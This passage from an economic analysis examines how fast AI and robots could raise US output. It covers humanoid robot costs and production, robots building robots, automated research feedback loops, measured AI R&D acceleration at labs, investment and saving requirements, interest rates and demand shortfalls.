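The same arithmetic applies to Denain and Rivière's more optimistic range. If humanoid production grew at a constant rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would build about 7.5 million in those three years. Even if all of them went to the United States and each replaced two workers, they would add less than 9 percent to the country's labour. That is a large change for three years, but it would raise GDP by only about 5 percent until the stock of other capital grew to match.

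### How cheap could robots become?

Manufacturers would expand faster if robots were much cheaper than workers. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a set of rough estimates, starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of production. If robots follow the same pattern, then

cost after *n* doublings = $100,000 × 0.8^*n*

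and ten doublings, which multiply production by about a thousand, bring the cost down to roughly $10,000. Todd thinks it could eventually fall to $2,000, since a humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car.

A $10,000 robot that runs day and night for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance doubles that, and electricity adds 3 cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects that cost to become negligible within six years as algorithms improve. The total would then be below $1 an hour. Even a robot five times slower than a person would do an hour of human work for less than $5.

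Prices have recently fallen more slowly than this. According to IDC, the average humanoid sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, compared with about $37,000 a year earlier, while shipments rose more than fivefold. Prices therefore fell about 9 percent per doubling. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price by about 60 percent instead of 90. The average also depends on which models people buy, so a single year is weak evidence. But a robot already costs much less than several years of an American worker's wages, and few firms use one for real work. This suggests that what robots can do is a bigger obstacle than what they cost.

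Todd's estimate of production is much higher. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 million tonnes in total. If car factories switched to making 80-kilogram robots and kept half their capacity, they could make nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. That is about 60 times the 15 million that Denain and Rivière think would take unusual luck to reach.

The two estimates differ so much because Todd counts kilograms and Denain and Rivière count parts. A car plant has plenty of steel and floor space but no supply of precision joints. One reader of Todd's essay similarly objected that a factory depends on several layers of suppliers around it and that makers still assemble such precise machinery largely by hand. The reader thought scaling up would take 20 years. Todd accepts that scaling up would take much longer without car factories. If output doubled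 every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, though Todd guesses that advanced AI could make this 2 to 10 times faster.

### Robots that build robots

None of these production estimates depends on robots making more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, considers what would happen if robots did make more robots. It describes three stages, starting after AI has learned to do most cognitive work.

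In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. A builder might wear a camera and an earpiece, and AI would advise on each step while coordinating the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They get a factor of 2 from bringing average workers up to the level of the best, 3 from running every firm as well as the top ones, and 2 from office workers who switch to manual jobs.

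A gain of that size would more than double GDP without any new robots, but the evidence for it is thin. The first two factors overlap, because the best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers. Top firms also tend to have better equipment, which advice can't replace. The third factor requires tens of millions of people to change occupations.

In the second stage, robots and automated factories do all the physical work, including making more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the robot population would first double in about a year, compared with six years for its most recent doubling. They reach the one-year estimate in two ways.

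One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If everything they made were more factories and machines, that capital would double in about two years, and good management by AI might shorten that to a year or less. But the $5.4 trillion excludes the mines, power stations and railways that factories rely on. For the whole US economy, where capital is 3.5 times yearly output, the same method gives a doubling time of three and a half years, even if people consumed nothing. That capital includes houses, which robots don't need, so the true doubling time is probably between the two estimates.

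The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, covering its $100,000 cost in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because the factories must also be built, then shorten it because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. The calculation values every robot's work at today's wages, but wages for manual work would fall as robots became common, so later robots would take longer to pay for themselves.

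Growth could then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so growth would have to slow at some point. The note leaves out resource limits for simplicity. In its third stage, microscopic machines build other machines, and their population might double in days or weeks, as fruit fly populations do.

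Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. It is most useful as an argument about the long run. Once robots can do every step of making robots, human labour no longer limits how fast their number can grow. Robots still struggle with ziplock bags, and the note gives little reason to expect them to do every step before 2030.

### Mines, power and permits

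The robots themselves would need little material or electricity. About 32 million humanoids would weigh 2.6 million tonnes, or 2 percent of the weight of the cars the world makes each year. An Optimus uses about 0.3 kilowatts, so running all 32 million at once would take 10 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of what US power stations produce on average. If each robot needed another kilowatt for computing, that share would rise to about 8 percent.

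The work robots do would use much more material than the robots themselves. Robots can't build houses without cement and timber, or extend the electricity grid without copper. A new mine often takes more than ten years from discovery to production. Automation is already common in digging, where Rivière and Denain count thousands of driverless haul trucks. But surveys, permits and finance take up much of the time before digging starts.

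Faster construction doesn't help much with projects that spend most of their time waiting for approval. Suppose a power line takes six years to get its permits and two years to build. Robots that worked ten times as fast as people would shorten the project from eight years to a little over six. AI could prepare the applications faster, but officials would still have to review them, and neighbours could still go to court.

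Lead times also make it hard to double the number of robots every year. If a factory takes two years to build, as it does in most Western countries, firms must always have three times as much capacity under construction as they have open. Few investors would take that risk unless they were sure of the demand. In China, where a factory takes nine months to build, the capacity under construction would only have to be about 70 percent of what is open.

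Rapid growth in robot numbers is therefore most likely to start in China, which already makes nearly all humanoids. American firms could import the robots if trade policy allowed it, as they import servers now. But they would still have to build a larger economy's houses, power lines and hospitals in the United States, under American rules.

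## Would automated research speed up growth further?

AI that could do research might design better robots, cheaper power stations and more capable AI, which would loosen many of the limits on growth. Estimates of how soon this would matter vary widely. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, additional research raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which growth becomes infinite within six years. Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, and the results differ mainly because research can speed itself up in the second model. The low figure is probably more accurate for 2030, because new ideas take years to reach most of the economy.

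### The ideas production function

In growth theory, an idea is anything that lets people produce more with the same inputs, such as a stronger alloy or a better way to run a warehouse. Two factories can't use the same machine at once, but every factory can use the same idea, so a single invention can raise productivity everywhere. Economists describe the supply of ideas with an ideas production function. Korinek and colleagues use this one:

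growth rate of ideas = constant × research input / (stock of ideas)^2.86

Research input is what society spends on researchers, equipment and computing, after inflation. The exponent of 2.86, based on work by Bloom and colleagues, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock of ideas grows. If the stock doubled, the same research input would make it grow only about a seventh as fast. Without AI, research input in the model has to rise by almost 5 percent a year to keep the stock of ideas growing at 1.67 percent.

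Easy gains also run out in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that developers have already made. They removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

A lasting increase in research therefore speeds up growth only for a while. Ideas accumulate faster at first, but new ones become harder to find, until growth returns to its old rate. By then, each percent of additional research has made the stock of ideas about 0.35 percent (1/2.86) larger than it would otherwise have been.

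### The extreme scenario

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI makes GDP 32 percent higher in 2030, or 0.28 on the logarithmic scale. The model sets research spending at a fixed share of GDP in any given year, so research input also rises by 0.28. The long-run rule then gives

0.35 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10

and the stock of ideas ends up about 10 percent higher than without AI. Ideas raise only the productivity of labour in this model, so the eventual gain in TFP is about 6 percent.

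Very little of the eventual gain arrives by 2030. The additional research raises the growth of ideas from 1.7 to about 2.2 percent a year, but most of that research comes after 2027. Even if it had all come at once, half of the gain would take about 13 years to appear.

GDP would double if ideas doubled and capital kept pace. Under the same equation, ideas would double in ten years only if research input jumped to about 13 times its current level and stayed there. The United States spends about 3.5 percent of GDP on research, so that much research would cost nearly half of GDP at today's prices. Research could double GDP that quickly only if AI made research far cheaper.

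The model mostly excludes faster growth from automated research. AI increases research by enlarging the economy, and with it the research budget, but it doesn't help researchers more than it helps everyone else. New ideas don't improve AI, because the scenario fixes AI's capabilities in advance. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound. They also note that the scenario's assumed cost savings may already include the gains from AI improving itself. Adding a separate boost for faster AI research could count those gains twice.

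Assuming a fixed research share also leaves out how firms might respond to automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models invention as the combination of existing ideas, so growth depends on how many combinations succeed each year and how far each one advances knowledge. When automation makes discoveries more frequent and research cheaper, more firms have a reason to do research.

### When advances in one field feed others

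Davidson and colleagues model several fields of research at once. Better AI software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let AI companies run more software. The researchers call this a technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

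On Korinek and colleagues' numbers, a 1 percent increase in ideas eventually raises GDP, and so the research budget, by about 1 percent. The larger budget yields another 0.35 percent of ideas, and the next round yields 0.12 percent. The gains shrink with each round of the loop, so the total increase in ideas levels off at about 1.5 percent.

Progress that would fade in one field alone can accelerate when advances in each field speed up the other. Suppose a 1 percent advance in software leads to a further 0.6 percent in software and 0.5 percent in chips, and a 1 percent advance in chips leads to a further 0.6 percent in chips and 0.5 percent in software. Software alone would gain 0.6 percent in the next round, then 0.36 percent, and progress would die out. But if both fields advance by 1 percent, each gains 1.1 percent in the next round and 1.21 percent in the one after, and the gains keep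 growing.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research but only 5 percent of research tasks in other sectors. In the simulation, this is enough to make growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The simulation is a reason to take an acceleration seriously, but it doesn't establish when one would happen, because no laboratory has fully automated software research.

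Forethought estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself, once AI has automated AI research. It gives about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips. The estimates draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, so they aren't independent support for the simulation. Making more chips is the loop most likely to work, but it is probably also the slowest, since companies have to build chip factories and power stations before they can run more AI.

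### Could software improve itself without more chips?

Tadepalli's paper examines the fastest loop, in which AI improves its own software while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay the same. This requires that AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and it has to get more efficient so that the same chips can run more AI researchers.

How much AI can speed up research depends on both the share of research tasks it can do and the number of AI researchers a company can run. In the model, tasks substitute poorly for one another, so if people still have to do half of them, even unlimited AI can raise research output only about sixfold. If people do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. A company gets near those limits only if it can run enough AI researchers. If a system can do every task but needs all of the company's chips to replace ten people, it adds only ten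 people's work.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, which is the number of times capability or efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if both returns exceed one. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, based on the length of tasks AI can complete. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of the simulations.

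Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency, because published estimates of its rate of improvement differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which could slow the loop.

### Parallel researchers and slow experiments

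An AI company can copy an AI researcher thousands of times, and each copy may think faster than a person. The economist Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), argues that many fast AI researchers could not all work in parallel. Some steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and researchers who start from the same knowledge often pursue the same idea. Copies of one model may be especially likely to do this.

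Economists allow for duplicated work by raising research input to a power below one. If the power were 0.5, 100 times as many researchers would produce ideas only ten times as fast. Korinek and colleagues use a power of one, so their estimate is optimistic on this point.

Faster thinking avoids some of the duplication, since one researcher can take many steps in a row, but the researcher still has to wait for experiments. In AI, these run on the same scarce chips that companies use for everything else. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

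software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

With this formula, if the company buys no more computing, ten times as much research labour speeds up progress only 3.5-fold, and doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

Outside software, experiments usually take longer and cost more. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test in patients. If AI designed it instantly, the total would fall from ten years to eight. AI could also propose ten times as many drugs, but hospitals couldn't test them all without recruiting far more patients. The larger benefit might come from choosing better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail. Simulations could also replace some experiments, but researchers would first need enough real results to know when to trust the simulations.

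### What AI companies have measured

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

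The estimate rests on an index that combines many AI tests. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Lorica also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help its competitors.

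METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has more experiments to run and a strong reason to buy more computing for them, so part of the acceleration comes from the extra chips. AI has made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast if it accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, and less than about 1.5 times as fast if it accounts for under half. AI already makes a noticeable difference on either estimate, but on Tadepalli's view, further acceleration would also require more spending on chips.

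METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. A single estimated doubling of speed is weak evidence for that, and the actual increase may have been as small as 1.1-fold. Anthropic nevertheless stated in an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models.

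At OpenAI, AI agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

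Completing more tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind measures of completed tasks because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People there still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar point about an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI made that half instant, research would go only twice as fast, assuming the other half took as long as before and no other work could replace it.

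In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. When one of its models beat the trend, the company credited more computing and organisational investment. A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building new AI a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless things changed quickly or AI's help had only kept progress at its usual pace.

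### From faster AI research to higher TFP

All these measurements concern how fast AI models improve, but better models raise TFP only if firms use them. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, AI had raised TFP by at least 0.25 percent by mid-2026. If a new model doubled the saving per use but firms used it no more widely, the gain would rise only to about 0.5 percent. A better model should encourage wider use, but faster progress could also lead some firms to wait for the next one.

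Making research cheaper would add little unless society also did more of it. If AI did all of today's research for nothing, the country would save at most the 3.5 percent of GDP it now spends. Any larger gain would require additional discoveries, many of which affect output only after someone builds something. A better turbine design raises productivity when a power company replaces an old turbine, which may have decades of use left.

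Mathematics is an extreme example of the gap between a discovery and its effect on output. When AI proves a famous conjecture, mathematicians have often already worked out what would follow if it were true. The proof may eventually lead to useful methods, but it doesn't immediately make anything cheaper to produce.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof. But engineers have to charge and discharge a new battery thousands of times to test it, and then build a factory to make it. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can reason about very hard problems, but weaker evidence that it can speed up research on batteries or drugs.

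Automated research could raise TFP soonest where it produces software. An airline could install a better scheduling program within weeks and save fuel on the planes it already owns. But the program can't save more fuel than the airline was wasting, and a second, better version would have less left to save.

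## Would there be enough saving and enough demand?

Most ways of doubling GDP need more machines, buildings and power stations. If the capital stock stayed at 3.5 times a year's output, the United States would need another $110 trillion of capital to double GDP. To build that in five years, it would have to invest about 70 percent of its output, more than three times its current share. A shortage of saving is therefore a serious obstacle to a quick doubling. A shortage of customers could also slow growth, but it would probably reduce output only if the owners of capital neither spent nor invested most of what they earned, and the government did little to offset this.

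### How much would the country have to invest?

Investment has to replace the capital that wears out and add enough new capital to keep up with output. If capital stays at a fixed multiple of output,

investment share of GDP = capital per dollar of output × (growth rate + depreciation rate)

To double in five years, GDP must grow 14.9 percent a year. With Korinek and colleagues' figures of $3.50 of capital per dollar of output and 5 percent annual depreciation, that growth requires investment of 3.5 × (0.149 + 0.05) = 0.70, or 70 percent of GDP. The last two columns of the table show how much less an economy with more productive capital would need to invest.

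| Growth per year | $3.50 of capital per dollar of output | $2 of capital | $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| 7.2% (doubles in 10 years) | 43% | 24% | 12% |
| 14.9% (doubles in 5 years) | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | impossible (over 100%) | 70% | 35% |

US private fixed investment is about 17.5 percent of GDP in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, and government investment adds a few percentage points. Doubling GDP in ten years would require an investment share close to China's, which has been more than 40 percent of output for most of the past two decades.

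If the United States moved at once to investing 70 percent of its output, consumption by households and government would fall from about 80 percent of output to 30 percent, a drop of more than 60 percent. Even with output growing by 14.9 percent a year, consumption would take about seven years to return to its old level. Few people would accept that cut to be richer in the 2030s.

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has the same problem, although GDP rises by only 40 percent between mid-2026 and 2030. A rough calculation from their figures for GDP and capital suggests investment would have to average about three quarters of GDP over those three and a half years. Their model doesn't include saving decisions, and they allow for some of the capital to come from abroad. But the calculation is a reason to think GDP would rise more slowly than in the scenario, even if AI were that capable.

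### Cheaper machines and foreign money

AI could lower the required investment by making capital more productive. A factory that also runs at night produces more with the same building, and better software gets more work out of the same chips. If a dollar of output needed only $2 of capital, a doubling in five years would take 40 percent of GDP instead of 70. Cheaper capital goods would also lower it. If they all cost half as much relative to other goods, the same machines and buildings would take 35 percent of GDP instead of 70. Computers get cheaper quickly, but houses, offices and power lines, which make up much of the capital stock, do not.

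AI capital produces a lot per dollar but wears out fast. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, a dollar of it produces $1.20 of output a year, a third of which goes to its owners. With depreciation of 25 percent a year, the sector could grow by 14.9 percent a year by investing a third of its output. If capital received two thirds of the output instead, the sector would have to invest two thirds to grow as fast. If short-lived hardware raised average depreciation across the economy from 5 to 10 percent, with capital still at 3.5 times output, the investment required would rise from 70 to 87 percent of GDP.

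Foreign investors could supply part of the money. GDP measures what a country produces, whoever owns the machines, so US GDP could double even if much of the profit went abroad. But if Americans financed investment worth 20 percent of GDP and foreigners financed the other 50 percent, foreigners would have to send nearly $16 trillion a year. The rest of the world saves somewhat more than $20 trillion a year and uses most of it at home, and other countries would probably want to build data centres and robot factories too.

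### What happens when capital is scarce?

In many textbook models, a single household lives forever and saves whenever the return on capital exceeds its impatience. Its saving brings the return back down, so in the long run investors supply any amount of capital at the same return, and workers receive all the gains from automation as higher wages.

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) drops this assumption. In its model, households lose all their wealth at random times, for instance when someone dies and leaves nothing to the next generation. Others have to keep rebuilding the stock of wealth, and they build a larger one only if the return is permanently higher. The gap between the return and people's impatience is proportional to capital's share of income after depreciation, so automation raises the return by raising that share. The paper estimates that the return on investors'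 wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest rates on government bonds have fallen.

Korinek and colleagues use a simplified version of this idea. Without AI, a dollar of capital costs its user 11.5 cents a year, of which 6.5 cents is the owner's return and 5 cents covers depreciation. Investors supply 3 percent more capital for every 1 percent that AI raises this rental price. Moll and colleagues' figure would be about 6 percent. Korinek and colleagues halve it because much of the evidence points to a weaker response, and because saving takes decades to adjust fully. They also run the scenarios with other values. The table shows the extreme scenario in 2030.

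| Extra capital per 1% rise in rental price | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI | Return on capital after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 10.3% |
| 3% (main case) | +32% | +10% | 8.3% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 7.5% |
| unlimited | +43% | +30% | 6.5% |

Scarce capital halves the gain in GDP and turns a large wage increase into a decrease. In the substantial scenario, GDP varies less, from 6 to 10 percent above its level without AI, but the average wage still ranges from 2 percent lower to 6 percent higher.

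AI can lower wages because workers share the cost savings with the owners of machines. Suppose an office replaces a clerk with computing that is only slightly cheaper. Almost all of the clerk's wage then goes to the owners of machines, and the office saves little. If investors build few new machines, the extra demand raises rents on existing equipment, including builders' cranes and bakers' ovens. Employers who pay more for equipment have less to pay their staff. If capital is plentiful, rents stay low and the cost savings go into wages.

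Korinek and Suh give a more extreme illustration. Full automation only doubles output in their first example, where the economy has equal amounts of capital and labour. It raises output elevenfold in their second, where there is ten times as much capital and tasks are harder to substitute for one another.

### Why expected growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. A young couple who expect their income to double may buy a house now. If everyone does this, there is less saving to go around and interest rates rise. In the simplest growth model,

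real interest rate = impatience + *σ* × growth of consumption

A real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to consumption that rises over time. If *σ* is 1, each percentage point of growth adds a point to the real interest rate, so growth of 7.2 percent a year instead of 2 would add about 5 points.

Rapid growth therefore requires far more saving while making people want to save less. Korinek and colleagues' model doesn't yet include this drop in the desire to save. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year but the return on capital rises by only 1.8 percentage points, and they note that linking the two could raise the return substantially. Firms would then build fewer machines. The drop would be smaller if most of the gains went to a few owners, because workers who expect stagnant wages have no reason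 to save less. Workers who fear losing their jobs might even save more.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates can therefore show whether investors expect transformative AI. The paper considers AI that raises world growth above 30 percent a year and AI that causes human extinction. Either prospect would raise real rates. Extinction risk would do so by giving people less reason to save. In data on inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Those periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than points on the charts. Surveys of forecasters and data on unexpectedly valuable patents also support the link between real rates and growth.

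Wachter and Wachter expect safe interest rates to rise much less, using a model in which AI booms are rare after 2030. The next table shows their results for investors with moderate risk aversion. The last row describes an economy in which AI accounts for nearly all production, so one boom almost doubles consumption.

| Case | Safe real interest rate | Extra return investors demand on shares |
|---|---|---|
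| No AI | 3.6% | 0.4 points |
| Moderate scenario | 3.8% | 0.4 points |
| Singularity scenario | 4.2% | 1.0 points |
| AI dominates the economy | 4.2% | 3.5 points |

The safe rate barely rises because the growth is uncertain. In 24 years out of 25 there is no boom, and cautious people want safe savings in case none comes. Shares do best during a boom, when their owners are already rich and need the money least, so investors hold them only if they return more on average than safe assets.

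Most of the disagreement is about how certain the growth is. Investors who were sure of 30 percent growth would stop lending at 4 percent in either model. If investors are less cautious, the safe rate in Wachter and Wachter's last case also rises by about 2 points instead of half a point.

Financing gets more expensive either way. In the last case, the safe rate and the extra return on shares together rise by 3.7 percentage points. If investors demanded that much more from every project, the yearly cost of a dollar of AI hardware would rise from 40 to about 44 cents. This is an increase of only 9 percent, because most of the cost is depreciation. For ordinary capital, such as a power line, the yearly cost would rise by a third, from 11.5 to about 15 cents. Higher financing costs would therefore hold back data centres less than the houses, factories and power lines that a larger economy also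 needs.

### What can interest rates in late 2026 show?

Real interest rates have risen steeply. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was about −1.1 percent in mid-2021 and 1.9 percent in April 2026, according to the asset manager State Street. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reported that it had reached 2.91 percent by December 2. This is high compared with the 2010s, but only a little above the roughly 2 percent that these bonds paid in the mid-2000s, when hardly anyone expected AI to transform the economy. By the simple rule above, the yield would be several percentage points higher if investors were confident that GDP would double within ten years.

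AI companies and governments are both borrowing more, as Robertson points out in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double their total for 2025. The US budget deficit for the year was heading for $1.9 trillion, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026).

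In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) concludes from US data on saving and investment that the deficit is the main cause of higher yields. The deficit is larger than technology firms' bond sales, which supports this view. But bond sales understate AI's effect, because the firms also pay for data centres out of profits that they could otherwise have lent or returned to shareholders.

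Yields have also risen for reasons that have little to do with AI. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real yields jumping after the US tariff announcements of April 2025 and again after the start of the US–Iran war. In late November, Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026) linked a further rise to expected increases in central bank rates and, in Europe, to higher oil prices. Klein's *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (2026) instead attributes rising yields to growing confidence in the economy, with incomes and spending rising by about 7 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Part of that confidence may come from AI, but yields alone can't show how much.

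Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, estimated the real short-term rate that investors expected five to ten years ahead, which had risen by about a percentage point since 2020. They tried to separate the causes of the rise by looking at how the rate moved around particular events. Its movements in the three days around each major AI release added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it.

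This is evidence against the idea that AI optimism had pushed up long-term rates by 2025. But investors may learn about AI gradually rather than on release days, and the data end before the steep rise of 2026. Falling yields are also hard to interpret, since AI could lower them in several ways. Workers might save more because they fear for their jobs, and faster growth would bring in more tax revenue and make government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* puts the rise in US tax revenue at 1.53 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, though Congress could offset that gain with tax cuts.

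The Federal Reserve's leaders disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates, as Christensen and Rudebusch describe. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects AI to raise the normal interest rate by increasing investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will hold down inflation by expanding what the economy can produce, which would allow lower rates. Barr's reasoning seems stronger for the years of heavy building, because data centres add to demand before their computing adds to supply.

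### Who would buy the output?

Even if savers and foreign investors paid for all the machines, demand could fall short. If machines replaced most workers, those workers would have no wages to spend on what the machines produced. Imas illustrates the problem in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

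Real owners can buy new kinds of products, as earlier generations did when air travel and video games appeared. They can also invest, and a firm's order for a robot creates demand just as consumer spending does. An economy growing by 15 percent a year might need to invest 70 percent of its output, leaving 30 percent for consumption. So during very fast growth, too little saving is a more likely problem than too little spending. But investment can't replace consumption forever, because investors build machines expecting that someone will eventually buy the products.

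Falling prices also help, since a given wage or pension buys more. But people may not want to buy that much more. Imas mentions artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People now use vastly more light, but not 40,000 times as much, and it takes up only a tiny part of their spending.

Workers may also keep more of their income than the island story suggests. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers together earn about as much as they would without AI, so owners only have to buy or invest the additional output. But office workers as a group lose 31 percent of their wages, and people who fear they will be next may cut their spending early. The model leaves out this effect on demand, which is another reason its GDP gain of 32 percent may be too high.

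### When could output fall?

Imas turns the island story into a simple model. It leaves out investment at first, so firms produce only what consumers buy:

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

Baseline spending is what people buy regardless of their income. Output equals baseline spending divided by the share of each extra dollar of income that goes unspent. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so with a labour share of 60 percent, average spending is 62 cents per extra dollar. If baseline spending is 38, output is 38/0.38 = 100. If AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent, which raises baseline spending to 40, average spending falls to 23.5 cents per extra dollar and output drops to 40/0.765, or about 52.

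With these numbers, output falls if the labour share drops below 57 percent. If lower prices instead more than doubled baseline spending, output would rise even if workers earned nothing. So the result depends mostly on how much more people buy when prices fall.

The version without investment is too pessimistic. It implies that a fall in the labour share from 60 to 56 percent would by itself cut output by about 7 percent. But the US labour share fell by slightly more than four points in the four decades after 1980, while output more than doubled.

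Imas then adds investment, which starts at 15 percent of output. To keep output at 100 after wages fall, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37, because firms respond to weak sales by investing less, which weakens sales further.

Investment of more than 50 percent of GDP would be useful in an economy growing by 15 percent a year, but far too much in one growing by 2 percent. The danger of a demand shortfall is therefore greatest if AI replaces workers quickly without creating many profitable things to build. Imas considers a fall in output unlikely, because that would also require owners who want almost nothing more and governments that do nothing. A smaller shortfall that slows growth is more plausible.

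Central banks can respond by cutting interest rates, at least until rates approach zero. The two-year US government bond yielded 4.86 percent in early December 2026, so the Federal Reserve would have more room to cut than it had for most of the 2010s. If lower rates weren't enough, the government could give people money to spend. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, payments worth 9 percent of GDP, about as much as Social Security and Medicare cost together, would restore office workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. But they note that governments have mostly failed to compensate workers after past disruptions, such as the loss of factory jobs to Chinese competition.

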